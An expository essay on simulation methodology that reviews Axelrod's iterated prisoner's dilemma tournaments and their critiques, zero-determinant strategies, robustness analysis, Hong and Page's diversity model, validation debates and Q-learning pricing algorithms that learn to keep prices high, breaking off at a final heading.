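Defecting always scores more in a single round, but over many rounds a player can reward cooperation and punish defection. A strategy is therefore a rule for choosing the next move from the history of play. Two players who always cooperate score 3 points each per round, more than the 2.5 they would average by taking turns exploiting each other.

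### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 Axelrod invited specialists to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and received 14. Each played a 200-round match against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The program with the most points won. Two players who always cooperated would each earn 600 points in a match, and two who always defected would each earn 200.

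Anatol Rapoport submitted the winner, tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. It averaged 504 points per match. Axelrod published an analysis and held a second tournament. Tit-for-tat also won that one, which had 63 programs, including the random one, and match lengths that the entrants did not know.

Axelrod drew general advice on how to play the game from these results, although they came from two particular sets of opponents. As summarised in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024), he advised players not to try to outscore their opponent, to be "nice" (never the first to defect), to return both cooperation and defection, and not to be too clever.

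### Removing two entrants

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reprint the scores of every pairing in the first tournament (this Rapoport is Amnon, not Anatol). The top eight programs were all nice and earned about 600 against one another. Axelrod had noticed that their order depended largely on two "kingmakers", the programs by Graaskamp and Downing. The score table makes it possible to delete these two and recalculate the averages:

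| Nice program | All 15 programs | Without the two kingmakers |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 504 | 490 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 507 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 515 |
| Grofman | 482 | 504 |
| Shubik | 481 | 507 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 478 | 511 |
| Friedman | 473 | 507 |
| Davis | 472 | 506 |

Without the two kingmakers, tit-for-tat falls from first to last among the nice programs. It had earned 597 against each kingmaker, while Nydegger's program earned 433 and 158. Against the five other programs that were not nice, tit-for-tat did worse than any other nice program. All eight nice programs still finish above the rest.

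Rapoport and colleagues also changed the tournament format, dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sending each group's winner to a final. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11% of these tournaments, compared with 30% for Tideman and Chieruzzi's program and 25% for Stein and Rapoport's.

The success of the two programs that did better than tit-for-tat is weaker evidence against it than it looks. Both beat it by 600 to 595, the exact result of cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two. Those few points decided the finals between nice programs. Defecting at the end works only if a program knows when the match will end, and the second tournament ruled that out.

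When Rapoport and colleagues ranked programs by matches won instead of points, tit-for-tat came last, with no wins. It can never outscore an opponent, because it defects only in reply to a defection. They note that most sports count wins, but this measure suits the Prisoner's Dilemma badly. A program that always defects can never lose a match, even if it earns one point per round while others earn three. Players who care only about outscoring each other are playing a different game, in which they gain nothing by cooperating.

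### Rerunning the second tournament

The original code of the second tournament's entries survives. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight and colleagues got it running on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Axelrod had played each pairing five times, with game lengths fixed in advance. His report lists only four of the lengths (63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds), but it gives the average of all five as 151, so the fifth must have been 156.

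Tit-for-tat won 63% of the reruns, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so Axelrod's single tournament had more than a one in three chance of a different winner. Borufsen's program plays much like tit-for-tat, but it can break out of cycles of retaliation and stops cooperating with opponents that seem random or hostile.

Most other programs moved by only a few places. The main exception was Danny Champion's, which fell from second to twelfth. When a new match began, its code did not reset its count of the opponent's cooperative moves. Knight and colleagues corrected the error, but nobody knows whether it affected the published result.

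When they then added one to four newcomers from a library of 209 other strategies, tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of the time, depending on the number added. Its success was fairly secure, then, as long as the original entries made up most of the field. But the people who submitted those entries had read about tit-for-tat's first victory, and many had written programs to get along with it. On average, programs in the reruns cooperated 75% of the time.

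With all 209 newcomers included, Borufsen's program ranked 16th, the highest of the original entrants. It also finished ahead of tit-for-tat, in tenth place, when the original programs played with a 1% chance that any move would be reversed. One such mistake between two copies of tit-for-tat starts a series of alternating defections. According to Hoffmann's *Twenty Years on* (2000), Axelrod had also tried a 1% error rate and found that tit-for-tat still came first. But he had repeated his first tournament, and his players misread the opponent's move instead of making the wrong move themselves.

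### Thousands of random fields

Glynatsi and colleagues randomly drew between 3 and 195 strategies from a library of 195, chose a match length and a noise level, and repeated this about 11,400 times. For each draw, they ran four tournaments, one for each combination of noise or no noise and fixed or random match length. In tournaments with noise or random endings, they focused on draws in which the chance of a reversed move or of the match ending was at most 10% per round.

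Tit-for-tat was not among the top 15 strategies in any of the four types. No strategy came first in more than one type, but a small automaton that a computer had trained in noisy matches came fourth, second, second and fourth.

Part of this success may come from facing familiar opponents. Ten of the top 15 strategies in the standard tournaments were machine-trained against strategies from the same library. Two others defected in the last two rounds because their code could read the match length. A fairer test of a trained strategy would use opponents that were not in its training.

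Glynatsi and colleagues revised Axelrod's advice. They still recommend reciprocity, and also niceness if matches are long or free of noise. But they found that successful strategies were often clever and a little envious. In a noisy field, strategies that cooperated more than average tended to rank lower. They also advise players to match the average level of cooperation around them. This advice explicitly depends on the opponents, since a player can't follow it without knowing how much they cooperate.

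### The objection from the folk theorem

Game theorists had a more basic complaint, that theory already answered much of what Axelrod was using simulation to find out. Ken Binmore made this objection in his 1998 review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*. Since the 1950s, economists had known the folk theorem, which describes every outcome that a Nash equilibrium can sustain in a repeated game. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

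A short calculation shows how cooperation can be an equilibrium. Suppose both players use GRIM, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. If $w$ is the probability of another round, continued cooperation is worth $3/(1-w)$. Defecting earns 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

$$\frac{3}{1-w} \ge 5+\frac{w}{1-w},$$

which means that $w$ must be at least 1/2. Axelrod had announced a value of about 0.997 for his second tournament. But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, and so are many pairs who cooperate part of the time. If the future matters enough, some equilibrium supports almost any feasible pair of average payoffs in which each player gets more than 1.

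The theorem does not determine which equilibrium a population will reach. Axelrod tried to answer this by letting the tournament entries multiply in proportion to their scores, and tit-for-tat became the most common. Binmore credits him with drawing attention to the problem but disputes his answer. When Bruce Linster repeated the simulation, tit-for-tat made up only a little more than a sixth of the final population. Tit-for-tat came out on top in five of the six starting populations Axelrod tried, but in only about a quarter of cases when Linster explored the starting populations systematically.

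When Linster replaced the tournament entries with all 26 automata that have at most two internal states, GRIM usually took more than half the population. GRIM never forgives, so forgiveness was not necessary for success there.

Axelrod later allowed new strategies to arise by mutation, in 40 runs of 50 generations each. Eleven of these runs ended with thriving "mean machines", strategies that begin by defecting and cooperate only with opponents they can't exploit. Axelrod expected them to die out once they had eliminated their victims. According to Binmore, Dominik Probst's much longer runs showed that the early success of strategies like tit-for-tat faded instead. Axelrod's runs had been too short to show this, as they had been in his norms game.

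The simplest mean machine defects first. After that, like the two-option learner, it repeats a move that earned a good payoff (5 or 3) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0). Two copies playing each other defect once and then cooperate. Against a player who always cooperates, the machine always defects.

### No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everybody uses it, selection drives out any small group of players who do something else. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) proved in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises, is evolutionarily stable when players are likely enough to meet again. With the usual payoffs, their proof applies when the chance of another round is above 1/3, according to the formula in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs,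 1996).

Consider a population of tit-for-tat players. A few mutants play tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. The two types always cooperate with each other and earn the same, so selection cannot remove the mutants. Now suppose that mutation also keeps producing a few players of suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies. In 100 rounds against one of them:

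- Tit-for-tat retaliates, and the two take turns defecting. It earns 250 points.
- Tit-for-two-tats overlooks the first defection, and both cooperate from the second round. It earns 297 points.

The more tolerant mutants therefore spread. They are not stable either, since a player who defects in every other round can exploit them indefinitely.

The argument works for other pure strategies because a population that uses only one of them always plays the same sequence of moves. A mutant can play that same sequence and differ from the original strategy only in situations that never arise between the two. They earn the same until a third strategy creates such a situation, and the mutant will earn more than the original against some third strategy.

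Axelrod showed that tit-for-tat can be a best reply to itself, so no single mutant can earn more against it. But a strategy that is a best reply to itself can still be invaded by two kinds of mutant present at the same time. A study that introduces mutants one at a time, always into a uniform population, will miss this weakness.

The proof that no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable depends on situations that never arise, but every situation sometimes arises when players can make mistakes. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* proves that if players always have some chance of making a mistake, a pure strategy can be stable, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible history. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) describe populations without mistakes that keep moving between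 equilibria with different levels of cooperation. A simulation of such a population has no final winner, however long it runs.

### Strategies that fix the relation between scores

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that one player can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does. They called strategies that do this "zero-determinant", after the algebra in their proof.

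In one of their examples, player X remembers only the last round and cooperates with a probability that depends on it. In this table, "change" is X's probability of cooperating next minus what X has just done, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0:

| Last round | X's score | Y's score | X's chance of cooperating next | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
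| Only X cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| Only Y cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

X's probabilities have been chosen so that, in every row,

$$\text{change} = \tfrac{1}{26}\left[(\text{X's score}-1) - 3(\text{Y's score}-1)\right].$$

Over a long match, the average change must approach zero. The expected changes add up to the difference between X's chance of cooperating at the end and at the start, which can't be more than 1 in either direction. The right-hand side must therefore average zero too. If $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the long-run average scores,

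$$s_X - 1 = 3(s_Y - 1).$$

X's gain over mutual defection is three times Y's, and the argument holds for any strategy Y uses. X averages 3.73 and Y 1.91 if Y always cooperates, and both average 1 if Y always defects. Y can raise its score only by raising X's three times as much, so a player who adapts to maximise its own score ends up cooperating fully with an extortioner.

X can enforce $\alpha s_X+\beta s_Y+\gamma=0$ by setting the four changes equal to $\alpha$ times X's payoffs plus $\beta$ times Y's plus $\gamma$, provided the resulting probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Tit-for-tat is one such strategy. Its changes are 0, −1, +1 and 0, which make the two scores equal.

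### Why tournaments had not found them

A tournament compares only the strategies that people enter. Zero-determinant strategies need precisely related probabilities, so choosing four probabilities at random would almost never produce one. Most entrants wrote rules that seemed sensible, and nobody would arrive at probabilities such as 11/13 and 7/26 by thinking about reciprocity. Tit-for-tat, which is a zero-determinant strategy, did take part, but because it always ties, its results gave little hint that other such strategies can enforce an unequal split.

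Even if somebody had entered an extortioner, the ranking would probably have hidden its most interesting property, which is that it wins many of its matches. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin later ran a tournament that included both an extortioner and a generous zero-determinant strategy. Dyson, commenting on it in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), pointed out that the extortioner won many matches but scored few points, while the generous strategy did the reverse.

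The discovery did begin with a computer, however. In the same discussion, Press recalls searching for pairs of strategies from which neither player would gain by deviating. The program kept crashing, each time at a different point, and Press eventually noticed that all these points lay on a plane. The program relied on each player's strategy affecting that player's own score, and at these points it doesn't. This systematic search had found strategies that tournaments had missed. Press took the finding to Dyson, who a day later sent back general equations that covered all such strategies.

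### What happens when extortioners multiply

In Press and Dyson's analysis, X keeps the same strategy while its opponent adapts. In an evolving population, however, a successful strategy becomes common and must play against itself. Two extortioners of the kind above would have to satisfy both $s_X-1=3(s_Y-1)$ and $s_Y-1=3(s_X-1)$, which is possible only if both earn 1. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak raised this objection in their comment on the paper. *The Art of War* reports that Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze then found that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable in evolution, but can be effective if players can recognise their opponent's type.

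Generous members of the family avoid the problem. One of them enforces $s_X-3=2(s_Y-3)$, so X's score falls short of 3, the payoff for full cooperation, by twice as much as Y's. Two players using this strategy both earn 3. When Knight and colleagues added Stewart and Plotkin's strategies to Axelrod's second tournament, this generous strategy came first, Borufsen's program second and tit-for-tat fourth.

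Generous strategies do not always win either. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory experiments in which people played against computer strategies. The extortionate strategy earned more than the generous one when the sessions were long enough and the subjects knew their opponent was a computer. People who know a program will not give way have less reason to resist it, and the program never has to play against a copy of itself.

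### A procedure for choosing opponents

The researcher should first state which opponents the claim covers and how they were selected. If people submitted the opponents, the researcher should also say who was invited and what they knew about earlier results. If the researcher picks the opponents, it is better to include every strategy up to some level of complexity, as Linster did, than a few familiar ones. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* likewise recommends an unbiased set of strategies that make equivalent computational demands. A population of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and tit-for-tat leaves out many rules as simple as tit-for-tat.

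Next, the researcher should vary the field of opponents. Once the program has stored the score of every pairing, recalculating the results without each entrant in turn, and then without each pair of entrants, takes almost no extra computation. Random fields and new entrants test larger changes. The researcher should also vary noise, match length and payoffs, because these change how the same opponents behave or how many points their behaviour earns.

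A claim that a strategy will spread or last must be tested in an evolving population. The runs should start from different mixtures of strategies, include mutation, and allow several rare strategies to be present at once. If the population keeps changing, the study should report the share of time it spends at each level of cooperation. Opponents that learn during a match, as some pricing algorithms do, need separate tests.

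Last comes a search for the opponent that does the most damage. For a strategy that remembers only one round, this search can be exact. Press and Dyson proved that an opponent with a longer memory gains no advantage over such a strategy in an indefinitely repeated game. The opponent then faces only four possible situations, with two moves in each. By a standard result on decision problems of this kind, it has no need to randomise, so checking 16 rules with both opening moves is enough. Here are the results for some well-known strategies, without noise:

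| Strategy | Long-run average against itself | Lowest average an opponent can force |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 1 |
| GRIM | 3 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat that forgives a third of defections | 3 | 0.67 |
| Repeat after 3 or 5, switch after 0 or 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| The extortioner above | 1 | 1 |

In each case, an opponent that always defects does the most damage. But it rarely earns the most, and an opponent's earnings matter more for whether a mutant can invade. Against tit-for-tat, for example, a player earns the most by cooperating. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* studies how to find these highest-earning opponents. For strategies with longer memories, there are soon too many opponents to list, so the researcher has to use a search algorithm, which may miss the worst one.

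## Changing the model's assumptions and applying it to real agents

Removing an opponent from a tournament or changing the length of the matches leaves most of the model unchanged. A result may also depend on assumptions that no setting controls, such as how the agents search or what they can see. The researcher has to build a different model to test those assumptions.

### Robustness analysis

The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model of a complicated system contains false simplifications, so he recommended building several models that simplify in different ways and trusting the results they share.

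The philosopher Michael Weisberg later set out the method in steps. The researcher finds a result that several models share, identifies the core mechanism that produces it, and claims that the result will follow wherever that mechanism operates and nothing interferes. The researcher then checks how much has to change before this claim fails.

Weisberg's main example comes from Vito Volterra, who wanted to explain why predators made up a larger share of the fish caught in the Adriatic during the First World War, when there was less fishing. If $V$ is the number of prey and $P$ the number of predators, Volterra's model is

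$$\dot V = rV - aVP, \qquad \dot P = baVP - mP.$$

The numbers of prey, $V$, and predators, $P$, stay constant when $V = m/(ab)$ and $P = r/a$. Fishing kills both kinds of fish, so it lowers the prey's growth rate $r$ and raises the predators' death rate $m$. Prey therefore become more common and predators rarer, and a pause in fishing has the opposite effect. The model assumes that prey never run short of food. If the food supply limits them to $K$, the predator equilibrium becomes $P = (r/a)(1 - V/K)$, but fishing still favours the prey. Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman found the same effect in simulations that follow individual animals.

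Ryan Muldoon, Weisberg's co-author on the landscape model of research, applied robustness analysis to simulations in 2007. Mathematicians had complained that simulations are too complicated to verify, and experimenters that they have no connection to reality. Muldoon argued that the method can answer both complaints. If programs with different code and different simplifications give the same result, the result is unlikely to come from a mistake in one of them.

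Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova replied in 2011 that philosophers had greatly exaggerated the power of robustness analysis. Models of the same subject usually share some false assumptions, and agreement between the models doesn't test those assumptions. For example, both equations above assume that a predator never gets full, so they can't show what happens when predators do. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova regard robustness analysis as a way of discovering hypotheses, not confirming them. Merdes (2018), however, holds in *Collective Irrationality* that agent-based models can provide confirmation under the right conditions.

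Agreement between models is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that a result holds in the real system, and each model produces the result with probability 0.9 if it holds and 0.3 if it doesn't. If one model produces the result, the researcher's confidence should rise to 75%. If three models produce it and their errors are independent, it should rise to 96%. But if all three share the assumption that causes the errors, the second and third add no evidence, and the confidence should stay at 75%.

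If models differ in an assumption and could have produced different results, their agreement is evidence that the result does not depend on that assumption. The researcher should also remove the supposed mechanism and check whether the result disappears. When Edmonds and Hales set tolerance to zero and broke ties at random, tagged agents still donated to each other, which was evidence against tolerance as the explanation.

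### Diverse problem-solvers

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, used a simulation to argue that "diversity trumps ability". Their agents look for the highest of 2,000 points arranged in a circle. The program draws each point's height at random between 0 and 100, independently of its neighbours.

An agent has three different step lengths between 1 and 12, in a fixed order, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents. It looks at the point one step length ahead and moves there if that point is higher. It does the same with its second and third step lengths, then returns to the first, and stops when none of the three leads to a higher point. For example, an agent at point 194 with step lengths 1, 4 and 11 first looks at 195. If 195 is lower, it stays put and looks at 198. If 198 is higher, it moves there and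 looks at 209.

Agents in a group take turns. Each starts where the last one got stuck, and the search ends when nobody can improve. A group's score is the average height it reaches from all 2,000 starting points. Hong and Page compared the agents with the highest individual scores with agents picked at random, and averaged the results over 50 trials:

| Group | Best agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|
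| Ten agents, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| Twenty agents, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| Ten agents, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

They found a similar pattern with 200 to 10,000 points, two to seven step lengths per agent, and maximum step lengths of 6 to 20. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation with groups of nine on 1,000 landscapes. The random group won on 97.6% of them, with average scores of 94.82 to 92.53.

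The best agents do worse as a group because they have similar step lengths. On ten landscapes for which Grim and colleagues list the nine best agents, those agents had only four to seven of the twelve step lengths between them. Nine agents picked at random have about eleven on average. A group gets stuck only at a point that is higher than every point its members can reach from it. If a group's $m$ step lengths are chosen independently of the heights, a given point has a $1/(m+1)$ chance of being higher than all $m$ points the group can reach from it. Such a group therefore has about 333 sticking points on the circle if it has five step lengths, and about 167 if it has eleven.

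### A theorem about a different comparison

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which they offered as the logic behind the simulation. It assumes that no agent always finds the best solution, that for every other solution some agent can improve on it, and that one agent has the highest average score. It also assumes that agents are drawn at random with repetition, as if from an unlimited supply of copies. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, there are numbers $N_1 < N$ such that $N_1$ agents drawn at random do better than the best $N_1$ agents out of $N$. In a 2007 book, Page wrote that the claim that diversity trumps ability was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true".

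Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as stated. In her counterexample, two solutions tie for second place. Some agents move from one to the other, which satisfies the formal assumption even though they haven't reached a better solution. Ruling out ties corrects the theorem, and Grim and colleagues note that Page's book had already added an assumption that rules them out.

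Thompson's more serious objection is that the corrected theorem is trivial. She illustrates the proof with six agents and a die. Fifty throws choose the random group, which has a 99.9% chance of containing all six agents. Another 10,000 throws produce a pool in which the best agent appears well over fifty times, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of that agent, which all get stuck in the same places. So the theorem compares all the agents working together with one agent working alone, and it assumes that the group always succeeds and the single agent sometimes fails.

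The simulation makes a different comparison:

| | Theorem | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Random group | Large enough to include every kind of agent | Ten of 1,320 agents |
| Best group | Copies of one agent | Ten different agents |
| Can someone always improve? | Yes, by assumption | Almost never |
| Random group's result | Always finds the best solution | Averages 94.5 out of 100 |

The third row follows from the landscape. An agent at the second-highest point can improve only if the highest point is within the next 12. The chance of that is 12 in 1,999, or 0.6%, so all 1,320 agents get stuck there on nearly every landscape.

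Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replied that Thompson's mathematical criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity. Even if the theorem is valid, it supports a simulated result only if it covers the simulated agents. It does not cover ten agents out of 1,320, so the evidence for that comparison comes entirely from the simulation runs. The formula for sticking points is a much more modest result, but it applies to these agents and helps explain their scores.

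Thompson's criticism of the simulation itself was less successful. She reproduced its result but attributed it to randomness instead of diversity, because groups with the greatest possible diversity did worse than the median random group. She used Hong and Page's own measure of diversity, which compares step lengths position by position. It treats agents with steps (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although they can reach the same points. Grim and colleagues instead built groups to cover as many step lengths as possible, and these groups did clearly better than random ones. With this better measure of diversity, the simulation supports Hong and Page's explanation.

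Thompson also pointed out that the same measure could just as well be called hostility, since it counts disagreements between agents. Researchers could then report from the same runs that "hostility trumps ability", because running a program does not test whether its variables are named correctly.

### Smoother landscapes

Hong and Page had varied the number of points and steps, but they always drew neighbouring heights independently, so being near a good solution did not help in finding a better one. Grim and colleagues tested landscapes with slopes, which they made by drawing random heights for some of the points and joining these with straight lines. The smoothing factor is the average distance between those points.

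With steps of up to 12, random groups won at low smoothing factors, but the best agents won narrowly above a factor of about 4. At a factor of 6, the best agents averaged 76.0 out of 100 and the random groups 75.6. On the original landscapes, the random groups had led by more than two points.

The change also affects what "best" means. On the original landscapes, an agent's score on one landscape does not predict its score on another, so Grim and colleagues call the best agents the luckiest. On smoother landscapes, some agents do well repeatedly. At a factor of 6, nearly all of the best agents have the step lengths 1, which is good for climbing a slope, and 12, which can cross a valley. Grim and colleagues argue that an expert must be someone who can succeed on new problems of the same kind, so the original simulation had no experts.

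Other assumptions besides smoothness also matter. At a factor of 8, random groups again do better than groups of the best agents once agents can have steps of up to 24. Random groups also do relatively better when groups are larger, or when all the agents search at once and then continue from the best point anyone has found. Hong and Page had reported that the way agents work together did not seem to affect their findings. In many respects, groups that mix the best agents with random ones do better than groups of either kind alone.

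Some other models also suggest that variety helps. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (2023) discusses Hong and Page's model alongside others, including one in which solutions are strings of binary digits. Because these models represent problems differently, they give some evidence that the benefit does not depend on a circle of points. But they all model groups trying to solve a shared problem, so their agreement is little evidence that variety helps a committee whose members want different things.

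In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022), Reijula and Kuorikoski replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

### From the model to people

Hong and Page's result has had wide influence outside modelling. A brief to the US Supreme Court cited it to support diversity in the armed forces, and one author cited it as a reason to move away from evidence-based medicine. Philosophers have used it to argue that democracy makes better decisions than rule by experts. Holman, Berger and colleagues criticise this application in *Diversity and Democracy*.

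Hong and Page introduce the question with a firm that tests 1,000 job applicants, whose scores range from 60% to 90%. Their simulated agents' scores are much closer together. In the run they describe in detail, the best of the 1,320 agents scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. Members of the random group averaged 85.6 on their own, 1.5 points below members of the best group. The run does not show how a random group would perform if its members averaged 15 points below those of the best group.

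Evidence from people is mixed. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) describes a study by Krause and colleagues in which diversity beat ability when participants estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem.

Arnold argues in *What's wrong with social simulations?* (2014) that most such models are never properly compared with reality. He relies on a survey by Heath, Hill and Ciarallo of 279 articles on agent-based models from 1998 to 2008, which found that 65% were not completely validated. Complete validation required both conceptual validation, which checks that the model's mechanisms resemble the real ones, and operational validation, which checks its results against real data. Both are needed because a model with realistic mechanisms may still give wrong results, and a model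 may match the data for the wrong reasons.

Arnold's example of a good model is Thomas Schelling's account of segregated neighbourhoods. In the model, households move if too few of their neighbours are of their own colour, and segregation develops even if they would be content in a mixed area. Social scientists can measure how many neighbours of another colour people tolerate, and the measurement does not have to be exact because the result holds for a wide range of values. Arnold therefore considers a result robust enough if it persists across the likely measurement errors in its inputs. By contrast, he thinks the many simulations that followed Axelrod's tournaments have produced hardly any results that apply to real cases.

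In 2019 Michael Thicke criticised models of scientific communities, such as Zollman's, on related grounds. He argued that they should be judged by how accurately they represent and predict science, and that most cannot support advice on how to organise research.

Mayo-Wilson and Zollman reply that validation is necessary for some purposes but not others. Models of signalling can show that animals could develop alarm calls through very simple learning. This is enough to rebut the claim that only complex mental states could explain them, even if no real monkey learned that way. Predictions about an epidemic do need validation. When the US Centers for Disease Control asked several teams to simulate polio, it had them start from a real outbreak so they could fit their models to it before changing one variable. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman add that policy proposals made without a model also rest on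 untested assumptions about how people will respond.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Arnold accepts that a thought experiment does not need complete validation, but says that few simulations settle a question anyone was asking. None of the studies in the survey aimed at exact prediction, so the 65% includes some that may not have needed operational validation. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman warn against confidence based on a collection of models that share implausible assumptions. Their defence covers claims about what is possible, but it does not support recommendations based on an unvalidated model, except where people must act before better evidence is available, as they did early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

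Hong and Page's simulation passes the test for a possibility claim. Mayo-Wilson notes in a separate commentary that someone choosing a relay team would pick the fastest runners, and that many people assume the same principle holds for any team. The simulation shows that this principle is not true by definition. An employer needs more evidence, and could begin by giving applicants two problems of the same kind. If scores on the first problem hardly predict scores on the second, the "best" applicants may just have been lucky, as on the random landscapes. If the first scores predict the second well, the smoother landscapes are a better model of the employer's problems. The employer would still have to test whether real groups behave like the simulated ones.

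### Rewriting the conclusion

Hong and Page's abstract concludes that a team picked at random from a varied pool of intelligent agents does better than a team of the pool's top performers. It does not say what the agents do, how large the teams are or what problems they face. A version limited to the runs by Grim and colleagues might read:

Agents searched a circle of 2,000 points, each using three step lengths between 1 and 12, and took turns until none could find a higher point. On 1,000 landscapes with independently drawn heights, nine agents chosen at random reached an average height of 94.8 out of 100. The nine with the highest individual scores on the same landscape reached 92.5. The random group did better on 97.6% of landscapes. On smoother landscapes, tested 100 at a time for each level of smoothness, the best agents did slightly better than the random group once the randomly drawn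 heights were more than about four points apart on average along the circle.

The first sentence gives the agents, their parameter values and the horizon, since each search continues until the group is stuck. The landscapes are the test cases, and the last sentence gives the conditions under which the result reverses. A short abstract could keep the essentials: "On random landscapes, small groups of randomly chosen searchers usually beat groups of the best individual searchers, but on smoother landscapes the best searchers can win."

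## Agents whose rules are learned: pricing algorithms and language models

Hong and Page specified how their agents search, so anyone can work out what an agent will do at a given point on the circle. With many other artificial agents, the researcher writes only a learning procedure, and the agent learns its decision rule during the run. Two runs of the same program can therefore produce agents that follow different rules.

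Mathematicians can often prove where a single learner will end up if its environment never changes. But when several agents learn at once, as in fictitious play, each agent's environment keeps changing as the others adapt.

### Q-learning

Christopher Watkins proposed a widely used learning procedure, Q-learning, in 1989. The agent keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and every action $a$. The entry estimates the total reward from taking $a$ in $s$ and choosing well from then on. After each action, the agent changes one entry:

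$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the reward the agent has just received and $s'$ is the state that follows. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new information. The discount factor $\delta$, also between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward that comes one step later. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but it must sometimes explore by choosing at random, because it learns only about actions it tries.

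A market with two firms and two prices, from den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, makes a small example. A firm's profit per period is:

| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges the high price | 0.3375 | 0.1180 |
| Firm charges the low price | 0.3679 | 0.2229 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the high price counts as cooperation. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period. Suppose both firms charged the high price last time, and a firm's entry for doing so again is 6. Let $\alpha$ be 0.15 and $\delta$ be 0.95. If both charge the high price again, and the best entry in the next state is also 6, the firm's entry rises to 6.01. If the rival undercuts instead, and the best entry in the next state is 5, the firm's entry falls to 5.83, even though the firm made the same choice in the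 same state.

Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that, under certain conditions, a single Q-learner in a fixed environment finds the best rule. No general result of this kind exists for several Q-learners playing against one another.

### Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Competition authorities worry that pricing programs might learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used simulation to study this question in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* because they thought analytical results were out of reach.

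In their main experiment, two firms choose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price of 1.47 to just above the monopoly price of about 1.93. Each firm remembers both prices from the last period, so its table has 225 states and 3,375 entries. Each firm chooses at random in period $t$ with probability $e^{-\beta t}$, so it begins by pricing at random and explores less over time. Calvano and colleagues tried 100 values of $\alpha$ and 100 of $\beta$, with 1,000 runs for each combination.

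They counted a run as converged when neither firm's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all the runs converged, after anything from about 400,000 periods to several million. They then measured the profit gain,

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm after convergence, $\pi^N$ is the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ is the profit if both firms charge the monopoly price. The gain was between 70% and 90% throughout the grid. In the setting they studied most closely it was 85%, which puts profits about 44% above the competitive level.

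Economists regard high prices as collusion only if each firm keeps its price high because its rival would punish a cut. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to cut its price for a single period after the pricing algorithms had converged. If both firms had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival responded by cutting its own price to about 1.54 on average. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases the forced cut was unprofitable, typically costing the firm that made it 3–4% of its discounted profits.

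The profit gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four, and it was below 60% when a competitor entered and left the market at random. The researchers also tested conditions in which collusion should be difficult or impossible. The gain dropped to 16% when they cut the discount factor to 0.35, and it was also small when the firms had no memory. A gain of up to 12% could arise because the available prices did not include the exact competitive price.

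### Does a price war prove collusion?

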